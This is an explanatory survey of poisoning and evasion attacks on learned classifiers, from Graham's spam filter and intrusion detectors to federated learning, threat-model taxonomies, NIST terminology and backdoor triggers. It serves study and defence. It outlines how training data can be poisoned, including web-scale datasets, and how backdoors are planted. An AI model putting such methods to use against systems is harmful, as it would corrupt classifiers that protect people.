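# Poisoning and evasion attacks on learned classifiers, from spam filters to federated learning

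## How learned filters work and why they can be attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate for an email, normal or intrusion for network traffic, or "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. In a learned classifier, an algorithm derives the rules from examples, which gives an opponent two ways to attack. An evasion attack alters an input so that the trained classifier mislabels it, while a poisoning attack corrupts the examples so that the algorithm learns the wrong rules. Security researchers developed both ideas between about 2002 and 2013, mostly on spam filters and intrusion detectors. Researchers later applied them to image recognition and to models that many parties train together.

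### Training and use

During training, the algorithm receives examples, usually with the right label attached, and picks the rule that fits them best. During use, that rule labels inputs that nobody has labelled yet. The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to follow by hand. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counted how many times each word occurred in each pile, and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. Words that occurred only in the spam got 0.99, and words that occurred only in the legitimate mail got 0.01. When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them. For two words with probabilities p and q, the combined probability is

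pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

and anything above 0.9 counts as spam.

In Graham's mail, "madam" and "republic" each scored 0.99, which gives a combined score of 0.9999. "Describe", which appeared in none of his 4,000 spams, scored 0.01, so one "describe" cancels one "madam", leaving 0.5. Graham found a spam that had slipped through because it happened to contain many words from his own correspondence, including "perl", "python" and a friend's name. A spammer who knew those words could have added them deliberately.

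### What the errors cost

By convention, the "positive" class is whatever the operator wants to catch. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hostile one that it lets through.

In email filtering, a false positive does more harm than a missed junk message. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, set their filter to call a message junk only when its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. If the probabilities are accurate, that threshold suits someone who considers losing a real message 999 times as bad as reading a junk one, because the expected harm of the two errors is equal when the odds of junk are 999 to 1. They doubted that the probabilities were very accurate, but judged the threshold reasonable after looking at the values. Graham thought losing a real message was about ten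 times as bad as receiving a spam, which fits his lower threshold. He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because people stop checking the messages it catches.

An intrusion detector watches a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. A false negative can let an attacker take over the machine. False positives waste the time of whoever answers the alarms, and they can easily outnumber real alarms because intrusions are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) give Axelsson's figures: a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions, about ten records per intrusion, and a single security officer. So at most 20 records in a million are worth an alarm. Suppose the detector catches all 20 and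 wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000. The officer gets about 1,020 alarms a day, of which 2% are real. For two in three alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. An attacker who wants the officer to give up on the system therefore need not change it much. Raising the false-alarm rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would make the alarms nearly worthless, even though the detector would still classify 99.9% of harmless records correctly.

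An image classifier usually has many labels and no hostile class, and one mistake counts as two errors. For example, a photograph of Alice labelled "Bob" is a false negative for Alice and a false positive for Bob. The harm depends on how the label is used. A wrong label does little harm on a phone that sorts holiday pictures, but when a camera controls a locked door, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative keeps an employee out.

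### Where an outsider's data gets in

An attacker can easily reach a classifier in use, since anyone can send an email or a packet, or stand in front of a camera. In all three systems, a good part of the training data also comes from outsiders, even though it is supposed to be the defender's own.

Spam filters can use the spam they receive as training data. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, with everything deleted as spam going into the spam training set and everything else into the legitimate one. Every spammer thus writes some of the examples for the next version of the filter. But the spammer does not choose the labels, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues considered a serious limit in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). They thought it hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, and much easier to get them to mark a strange-looking but otherwise ordinary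 message as spam. The limit is weaker on web-based mail services, where some of the users who mark messages may be malicious. A sender also controls every word of the message but not its route, its arrival time or the information that mail relays add.

A network anomaly detector is a program that learns from traffic what is normal and flags departures from it. Huang and colleagues studied one that used traffic volumes on the links of Abilene, an American research network, and they assumed that its operators would retrain it every week on the previous week's unlabeled traffic. Anyone who can send traffic across the network can therefore add to the training data, up to the capacity of the links, but in their model the attacker cannot delay or remove other people's traffic.

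Recent datasets of web images are too large for anyone to inspect, and cost, privacy and copyright often keep the maintainers from distributing copies. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever controls an address today can change the image that people download from it. Anyone can gain that control by buying a lapsed domain name, though the buyer cannot change the caption, which is in the published list. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. After they reported the weakness, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted a check that the downloaded file matches the original.

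### The assumption that an opponent breaks

Training works by a substitution. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that is zero when rule f gives input x its true label y and larger when it does not. The algorithm looks for the f with the smallest total loss over the training examples:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

But the defender wants a small loss on future inputs, whose labels are not yet known. The training loss can be used to estimate that future loss if the training data and the future inputs come from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption, and observe that an attacker with some control of either the training data or the later inputs can easily break it. Poisoning attacks do so by changing the training data, and evasion attacks by changing the later inputs.

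The assumption also fails without an opponent. Junk mail changes from month to month, which is why Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on messages that had arrived after the ones they trained it on. Learned systems often still work after such changes, though somewhat less accurately. An opponent is worse because they choose how the data changes. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their training labels, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error is enough to teach them a particular mistake. Random errors partly cancel because they push the learned rule in different directions, while an opponent can choose errors that all push it the same way.

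A measured error rate is also a poor guide to how a filter performs under attack. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, but those spams were from 2002, when probably few spammers were trying to evade a filter like his. Once a spammer finds a message that gets through, the number of copies they can send before the filter changes is a more useful measure than the error rate.

Graham saw this problem, and he judged filters by how well they would perform if spammers knew exactly how they worked. He was fairly optimistic. He argued that to beat a filter trained on one person's mail, spammers would have to make their messages, including the headers, look like that person's ordinary mail, and that without the sales pitch the messages would sell very little. The need for a sales pitch limits evasion, but it limits poisoning much less, because a message sent only to corrupt the training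 data doesn't have to sell anything.

### Why retraining cuts both ways

The natural response to an opponent who changes tactics is to retrain on newer data. Sahami and colleagues gave this as a reason to use learned filters, because hand-written rules need constant tuning as junk mail changes, while a learned filter could adapt by itself. Graham gave the example of a spammer who replaces an "o" with a zero to hide a telltale word. After retraining, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the original word was, because legitimate senders don't write it.

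Each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to influence the classifier. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned that an adversary can shape how a learner's rule changes, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. The weakness is usually in how the defender chooses the new training examples. In the weekly traffic detector that Huang and colleagues studied, the defender uses last week's model to remove abnormal traffic, then trains this week's model on the rest. Slightly unusual traffic can get through and widen what the new model classifies as normal, which lets the attacker send slightly more unusual traffic the following week.

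The weak point in email filtering is that users have to notice the filter's mistakes. People notice spam in their inbox and correct the filter, but as Huang and colleagues note, they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. Mistakes that hide legitimate mail can therefore last longer than mistakes that let spam in.

Keeping all the old training data makes a model hard for an attacker to influence, but also slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. Discarding old data lets the model adapt faster but makes it easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues still regarded secure retraining as an open problem in 2011.

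### The attack and the intrusion

Security people use "attack" for almost anything hostile, which causes confusion when the target is a learner. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues used "attack" only for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against the computers that the system protects. Their 2010 paper illustrates the difference with a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the sales pitch may get through later. The harmless messages are the attack, even though they sell nothing and no reader would call them spam.

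In an evasion attack on a spam filter, the disguised message is both the attack and the spam. Some attacks don't require getting anything hostile past the classifier. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a security system to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop, so the merchant's goal is to cause false positives. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, one of which is influence over training.

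### Centralised and federated training

In centralised training, one party collects the examples and runs the learning algorithm on them. The examples may come from one person's mailbox or from the pooled records of many organisations, and the choice affects security. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a detector trained separately at each site has little data and cannot learn about a new intrusion before encountering it. A shared detector adapts faster, but an adversary with a copy can test intrusions against it until one passes. Graham preferred a separate filter for each user, partly because spammers would find it harder to tune their messages to thousands of different filters.

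In federated learning, the training data stays on the devices that hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns only an update, which is a proposed change to the model. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts another round. The aim was to learn from private material, such as what people type, without collecting it, so the operator cannot inspect the training data even in principle. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems outside their paper's scope.

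### Chronology

Kearns and Li published a theoretical analysis of learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1993, several years before the first learned spam filters.

- 1998: Pantel and Lin, and separately Sahami and colleagues, present what Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, took to be the first papers on Bayesian spam filtering, both at the same conference.
- 2002: Graham publishes *A Plan for Spam*. Tan and colleagues, and independently Wagner and Soto, describe ways to disguise an intrusion from detectors that monitor the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system.
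- 2004: John Graham-Cumming gives a talk at the MIT Spam Conference on beating an adaptive spam filter. Dalvi and colleagues model the contest between spammer and filter as a game.
- 2005: Lowd and Meek study how an attacker can reverse-engineer a classifier by sending it queries.
- 2006: Barreno and colleagues publish their classification of attacks. Newsome and colleagues describe poisoning attacks on a program that learns to recognise viruses.
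- 2008: Nelson and colleagues publish poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter.
- 2009: Rubinstein and colleagues publish work on poisoning a network anomaly detector.
- 2012: Biggio, Nelson and Laskov publish *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which extends poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to a widely used family of classifiers.
- 2013–2014: Biggio and colleagues publish evasion attacks that follow the gradient of a classifier's score, and Szegedy and colleagues do something similar to deep neural networks that recognise images.
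- 2016: McMahan and colleagues introduce federated learning.

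## How researchers describe an attacker

Whether a classifier is secure depends on who is attacking it. A spam filter may withstand a spammer who guesses blindly but fail against one who has a copy of the filter. Security researchers therefore state their assumptions about the attacker, which they call a threat model. Most threat models for learned classifiers derive from the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006, though several of its terms have changed meaning since.

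### Three axes

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes training through the training data. An exploratory attack doesn't affect training and works by probing the classifier or analysing it offline. Causative attacks roughly correspond to poisoning and exploratory attacks to evasion, although "exploratory" also covers attacks that only try to find out how the classifier works.

The second axis is the type of security violation. In an integrity attack, the classifier accepts hostile inputs as normal, so the errors are false negatives. In an availability attack, the classifier makes so many false negatives and false positives that it becomes "effectively unusable".

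The third axis, specificity, is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker cares about one input or a small set, such as a particular exploit that has to get past an intrusion detector, while an indiscriminate attacker is satisfied if any exploit gets past it.

The first two axes together give four main kinds of attack:

| Attack | Spam filter | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
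| Causative integrity | A spammer sends harmless mail containing the words of a planned sales pitch, and the filter learns that the words are legitimate. | An attacker adds extra traffic to a network during training, and the detector later misses a flood of traffic meant to disable a service. |
| Causative availability | An attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to block real mail that contains them. | An attacker poses as an infected machine and imitates traffic to a legitimate service, and the detector learns to block that service. |
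| Exploratory integrity | A spammer misspells telltale words or adds words that are common in real mail. | An attacker tries variants of an intrusion until one raises no alarm. |
| Exploratory availability | An attacker sends people a questionnaire full of spam vocabulary, and the filter blocks their replies because they quote it. | An attacker sends harmless packets that resemble an intrusion, and false alarms swamp the real ones. |

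Huang and colleagues describe both causative attacks on intrusion detectors. The extra traffic comes from their work on the Abilene network. The false infection comes from an attack that Chung and Mok designed against Autograph, a program that writes blocking rules automatically. Huang and colleagues also observe that known attacks by real spammers are mostly exploratory integrity attacks. Exploratory availability attacks are the hardest to illustrate, and the questionnaire and the decoy packets are hypothetical. In their 2006 table, Barreno and colleagues describe the attacker's task in exploratory availability attacks only as finding a set of points that the learner misclassifies.

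Each kind of attack can be targeted or indiscriminate. For example, an indiscriminate attacker might want a spam filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off, while a targeted attacker might want it to block only the orders customers email to a competitor.

Barreno and colleagues also used the axes to suggest defences, though they called these suggestions speculative. Against causative attacks they proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated rules and so limits how much the training data can shape the result. Against exploratory attacks they proposed hiding information. For most targeted attacks they suggested adding some randomness to the position of the decision boundary, because a small shift is more likely to change the answer for one chosen input than to hinder an attacker who will accept any error. The randomness also makes the classifier less accurate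 on ordinary inputs, and they left the right amount as an open problem.

### How the terms shifted

"Availability" soon acquired a narrower meaning. In the 2008 study of the SpamBayes filter, as Huang and colleagues recount it, the availability attacks made the filter discard legitimate mail, so the term meant false positives. Their 2011 paper contains both meanings. The formal definition covers both false positives and false negatives, but the explanation after it describes only harmless inputs that the filter blocks. If an attacker gets a spam filter to let everything through, this could count as an availability attack under the 2006 definition, because the filter has become useless, but it is only an integrity attack under the narrower one.

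The 2011 paper also added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's answers to infer confidential information from its training. Barreno and colleagues had noticed in 2006 that the position of the decision boundary might reveal something about the training data, but their second axis covered only errors, and a privacy attack need not cause any.

Huang and colleagues also described the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know which one, chooses how to corrupt the training data and how to alter the inputs that the classifier will later label. The algorithm learns from the corrupted data, and the resulting classifier labels the altered inputs. Influence determines which of these moves the attacker can make. An exploratory attacker can alter only the later inputs, while a causative attacker can corrupt the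 training data and may be able to alter the later inputs too. The other two axes determine which errors the attacker wants.

### A public algorithm

Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they described as standard security practice. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows the cipher and lacks only the key.

They also had a practical reason. An attacker who gets answers such as "request denied" can use them to map what the classifier accepts. This might take a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space if the attacker knows nothing about the shape of the decision boundary, but only a few well-chosen ones may be enough if the attacker knows the algorithm. A defender who relies on keeping the algorithm secret therefore loses most of their protection if the algorithm leaks.

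It is less clear what the defender can keep secret instead. Some systems hide the features, which are the properties of an input that the algorithm looks at. Barreno and colleagues thought this might be realistic for a system with few deployments, but they were doubtful about hiding the training data, because anyone who knows the problem already knows something about the data.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

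The three axes leave out much of what determines whether an attack works. Barreno and colleagues analysed an attacker who gradually shifts an anomaly detector until it accepts one particular intrusion. They classified this as a causative targeted integrity attack, but they also assumed that the attacker knows the detector's current state and supplies all of its new training data. An attacker who supplies 1% of that data and has never seen the detector would be classified the same way, despite having a much harder task.

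*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes an attacker more fully, by goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio, Roli and others had developed this description over the preceding years.

The attacker's goal includes the violation and specificity from the older taxonomy, plus error specificity. An error is generic if any wrong label will do, and specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. For example, an attacker trying to get through a door controlled by a face camera needs the label of someone who is allowed in. Spam filters don't need this distinction because each message has only one possible wrong label, but an image may have hundreds.

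Knowledge has four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the parameters, which are the numbers that the algorithm has learned. Biggio and Roli define the usual levels of knowledge by which parts the attacker has and which they must replace with a substitute:

| Level | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
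| Grey-box, substitute data | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Grey-box, substitute algorithm | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Estimated |
| Black-box | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute | Estimated |

A grey-box attacker collects similar data, trains a classifier on it and attacks that classifier, hoping the attack will also work on the real target. Researchers call this transfer. A black-box attacker can do the same, or can query the target and adjust the input based on its outputs.

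Biggio and Roli object to the idea that black-box attackers know nothing. Such attackers know what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on. They also need some idea of which changes will affect its output. For example, some malware detectors run a program and record its behaviour, so adding code that never runs does not affect their results.

An attacker's capability is which data they can change and how. For example, an attacker disguising malware has to keep it working, and one poisoning a training set can usually add only a limited share of the examples, called the contamination fraction.

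### The attack as an optimisation problem

Once these assumptions are fixed, finding the best attack becomes a mathematical problem. Write D for the examples the attacker starts with, Φ(D) for all the altered versions that the attacker is able to make, and θ for what the attacker knows. In the formulation of Biggio and Roli, the attacker chooses the altered examples D′ that best serve the goal, as measured by a function A:

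maximise A(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D).

For evasion, the attacker alters one input at a time. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, k the true class, and fₗ(x′) the score that the classifier gives to class l. An attacker who will accept any wrong label solves

maximise [the largest fₗ(x′) among classes l ≠ k] − fₖ(x′)

subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

The first line is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. The classifier makes a mistake when this difference is positive. The distance d is how far the attacker has changed the input, and d_max is the most they can change it. Suppose a filter gives a spam message a spam score of 7 and a legitimate score of 2, so the difference is −5. If each added word raises the difference by 2 and the attacker can add three words, it reaches 1 and the message gets through. If they can add only two,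 it reaches −1 and the filter still catches the message.

The bounds x_lb and x_ub limit each feature separately. If a detector counts the instructions in a program, a malware author can often add useless instructions but cannot safely remove working ones, so the lower bound on each count is its current value. In an image, the same bounds can allow changes to the object but not the background. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, they instead maximise the gap between the score for t and the highest score for any other class.

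A poisoning attacker has to predict what the defender's algorithm will learn, so the problem has two levels:

maximise L(D_val, w\*) over all D′ in Φ(D),

where w\* is the w that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ D′, w).

The second line is the defender's ordinary training, which sets the parameters w using the clean data D_tr and the attacker's examples D′ together. The training loss ℒ often includes a penalty for complicated rules. The first line is the attacker's goal: to make the resulting classifier do as badly as possible on D_val, a separate set of clean examples. An attacker who wants specific errors gives the examples in D_val the wrong labels they want the classifier to produce, and minimises the loss instead. A white-box attacker uses the real training data for D_tr, and a grey-box attacker uses a substitute.

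Poisoning problems take much more computation than evasion problems because every change to D′ changes w\*, so a simple search would have to retrain the classifier at each step. For simpler classifiers, researchers avoid some of this computation by replacing the second line with the equations that hold at its minimum. They can then calculate directly how a small change to a poisoned example affects the attacker's goal. Biggio and Roli report that this shortcut is too slow and unstable for deep networks, for which they had developed another method.

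The formulation also affects how researchers measure security. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a classifier's label, because they wanted to understand what the networks had learned. Biggio and Roli argue that this is the wrong test of security, since a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the mistake as certain as possible. They recommend gradually raising d_max or the number of poisoned examples and plotting accuracy at each step. A classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate under a strong attack.

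Their argument depends on solving the optimisation problem well. Attackers usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most, and this can lead to a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is secure. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack evaded a detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinear rule protected it. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio's group then published an attack that followed the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

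### Grading partial knowledge

Many real attackers know some things about their target, and "grey-box" covers a wide range of them. Researchers have not used "black-box" consistently either. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that the term had described both an attacker who knew all the features and one who had only the raw data. They proposed grading attackers along four dimensions:

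- **Features:** which features the attacker knows. The defender may have features that outsiders cannot calculate, or may hide their exact values.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack. It may be the defender's own, one of the same general type, or a guess.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has, and whether they are enough to train a good substitute.
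- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change, and what else changes with them.

One example in the literature is a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, but its training data is private and comes from customers' machines. An attacker can work out some of the features it uses, such as the system calls a program makes, but may not know about others, such as a reputation score. A single label like "grey-box" doesn't specify which of these things the attacker knows.

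Knowledge of features is separate from leverage, because an attacker may know about a feature they cannot change, or change one they don't know about. If a system predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit by reading Twitter, an attacker can post tweets to change how often certain words occur. The same tweets also raise the total number of tweets about the flaw, which may be another feature. Such side effects can strengthen the attack or cancel it out.

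Suciu and colleagues used the scheme to check whether earlier papers had stated the attacker's limits on each dimension and whether they had tested those limits. Carlini and Wagner had specified and tested what the attacker in their evasion attack knew about the algorithm, but had not discussed knowledge of the features. The training data was irrelevant because the attack does not use it.

Of the four dimensions, earlier researchers tended to test the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm. Black-box studies often checked whether an attack still worked when the attacker had guessed the wrong one. This choice was questionable because Barreno and colleagues had recommended treating the algorithm as public, and according to Suciu and colleagues, security companies often rely on secret features instead. When Suciu and colleagues limited attackers along the other dimensions too, an existing black-box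 evasion attack became less effective. The four dimensions do not include the contamination fraction or the number of queries, which are budgets that a researcher has to state separately.

### The NIST editions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to standardise these terms since 2019. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A new draft by Oprea and Vassilev (2023) replaced it in March 2023. NIST published a completed edition in January 2024 and a revised one in March 2025.

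The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) separates predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI. For predictive AI, it lists three goals for an attacker: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It defines an availability breakdown as users losing timely and reliable access to the service, so the definition does not depend on counting errors.

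The same edition replaces the choice between causative and exploratory with six capabilities:

- **Training data control:** the attacker inserts or changes training examples.
- **Model control:** the attacker changes the model's parameters, for instance by sending a false update in federated learning.
- **Testing data control:** the attacker alters the inputs that the finished model judges.
- **Label limit:** the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples, as in clean-label poisoning.
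- **Source code control:** the attacker changes the learning program or a library that it uses.
- **Query access:** the attacker submits inputs and sees the model's answers.

"Label limit" is an odd item in this list because it describes something the attacker cannot do. The other five cover more than the 2006 axis did. Barreno and colleagues had defined causative attacks by their influence over the training data, which leaves out an attacker who edits the model or the code. An attacker with query access can also mount an availability attack without interfering with training. Vassilev and colleagues give the realistic example of an energy-latency attack, in which the attacker sends inputs that take the model an unusual amount of time or power to process. Biggio and Roli had put only a dash in the corresponding cell of their table.

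Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, and a grey-box attacker, for which they cite Suciu and colleagues, is somewhere in between. They point out that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

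The standard still uses "targeted attack" in two senses. In its section on poisoning, the term means an attack that affects a few chosen inputs, while in its section on evasion it means an attack in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. Biggio and Roli had warned about this confusion and introduced "error specificity" as a separate term to avoid it.

The knowledge levels can be hard to apply too. Vassilev and colleagues classify the 2008 attacks on SpamBayes as white-box and write that the attackers knew the training data and the model. But Huang and colleagues, some of whom had designed those attacks, describe a version in which the attacker needs to know only the victim's language. That attacker fits grey-box better and is much more worrying for a defender, since almost anyone could carry out the attack.

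On 9 November 2026 NIST published Special Publication 2400-102 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft successor to its March 2025 taxonomy, which is open for comments until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The draft also replaces the term "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Its abstract still groups attacks by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and its keywords still include evasion and data poisoning, so the basic vocabulary for attacks on classifiers remains. The 2025 edition had separate indexes of attacks on predictive and generative AI, while the announcement describes a general index and a new one for agents. The 2025 edition remains NIST's finished taxonomy for classifiers until NIST completes the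 draft.

### Where backdoors fit

To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an image with the same patch. The attacker therefore changes both the training data and the later input.

Backdoor attacks fit the 2006 influence axis badly. They are causative because they change training, but so are attacks that only poison the training data. The difference matters to a defender, who can stop a backdoor by keeping the trigger out of later inputs but can't stop ordinary poisoning that way. Biggio and Roli define a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data. That definition suits backdoors but not the SpamBayes attacks, in which, as Huang and colleagues note, the attacker has no control over the legitimate mail that the filter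 later blocks. If someone writes a backdoor directly into a model's parameters, the attack isn't causative under the 2006 definition, because it doesn't involve the training data.

Attacks that use a trigger are also hard to classify by specificity. They seem indiscriminate because the attacker can add the trigger to almost any image, but targeted because images without the trigger keep their correct labels.

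Attackers are easier to describe with a list of their capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues write that a backdoor attack requires control of either the source code or both the training and testing data, and that no other attack in the literature requires both kinds of data control. The second claim is probably too strong. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues described a "red herring" attack on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer viruses by the features they share. As Huang and colleagues explain it, the attacker adds irrelevant features to the virus while Polygraph is learning, then removes them once Polygraph relies on them. This attacker also has to control both the training examples and the later inputs. The attack works like a backdoor in reverse, since the virus gets through when the planted features are missing.

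## What can be proved about attacking and defending a learner

For a few simple learners, researchers can prove how little effort an attacker needs to get past a classifier, or how much corrupt data a learner can tolerate. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argued that experiments cannot establish security, because a secure system has to withstand attacks nobody has tried yet. They also doubted that any analysis could give useful results for every attack in every circumstance, so they recommended studying specific attacks on specific algorithms. The resulting theorems depend heavily on assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls, and a small change in those assumptions can turn a reassuring result into an alarming one.

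### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 for each message it labels correctly, loses 1 for each spam it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each spam that gets through and loses something for each change made to disguise it, but cannot alter other people's legitimate mail. The model also includes a cost for each feature the filter measures, which is almost nothing for email but in counter-terrorism can mean large numbers of staff and expensive equipment.

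They worked out the game for naive Bayes, a method that treats the features of a message as independent pieces of evidence. For each feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, the filter calculates

log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

The filter adds these numbers and a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors. The odds of spam must exceed 5.5 to 1 if the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, and about 500 to 1 if the penalty is 1,000.

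Suppose a spam scores above the threshold by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. If change i lowers the score by Δᵢ and costs the spammer Wᵢ, the spammer looks for the set S of changes that solves

minimise Σ Wᵢ subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap, with both sums over i in S.

The spammer uses the cheapest disguise if it costs less than the 20 units that success is worth, and otherwise sends the original message. The costs partly represent lost sales.

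Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is hard because the spammer can't always just pick the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the gap is 4. One change lowers the score by 4 and costs 3, and two others lower it by 3 each and cost 2 each. The two smaller changes lower the score more per unit of cost, but the spammer would need both, at a total cost of 4, so the single change is better. With thousands of possible changes, this becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, this difficulty hardly protects the filter. The spammer can round the scores to whole steps and build up the answer from the lowest-cost way to close each smaller gap, using finer steps to make the result as precise as they like. In the slowest of Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, this took about half a second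 per email.

### The filter's reply

A filter that knows the spammer's costs can work out which disguise the spammer would choose for each spam. It can then correct its estimate of how likely each message is to be spam. Write A(x) for the version of spam x that the spammer actually sends. The corrected probability of message x′ among spam is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x with A(x) = x′.

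The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because the spammer cannot change it. Checking every possible original would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues counted only the originals that differ from x′ in one feature and found that this worked well.

They tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the two filters made these errors:

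| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 spams missed, 2 legitimate messages blocked | Not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 missed, 2 blocked | 93 missed, 0 blocked |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 missed, 2 blocked | 94 missed, 0 blocked |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 missed, 2 blocked | 164 missed, 1 blocked |

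Adding twenty words to each spam got every one past the ordinary filter, while the filter that accounted for spammers' disguises did as well as if there had been no attack. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. A message that looks like easily disguised spam is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

These results assume that both sides know each other's costs and that the training data is clean. They also assume that the spammer knows the naive Bayes model exactly but does not suspect that the filter will adapt. Most importantly, the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter. The corrected formula raises the probability of only the lowest-cost disguises, so a spammer who added one more good word than necessary could get through.

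A more satisfying solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but calculating it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In general there are far too many strategies to search. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2^(2ⁿ) possible classifiers, so five features already allow about 4.3 billion classifiers.

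They simulated repeated play instead, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's answers after each round. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled. Once good words appeared in a lot of spam, they no longer indicated legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and they then began to indicate it again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values, both well above the ordinary filter's.

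### Finding the boundary by trial

Most spammers do not have a copy of the filter, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and can submit any other input to see whether it is flagged. The attacker knows the features but not their weights. Each input x has a cost a(x), which measures how much worse it serves the attacker than an ideal input would. For a spammer, the ideal input is the message with the best sales pitch.

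Write c(x) = 1 if the classifier flags x and c(x) = 0 if it accepts it. The lowest cost at which anything gets through is

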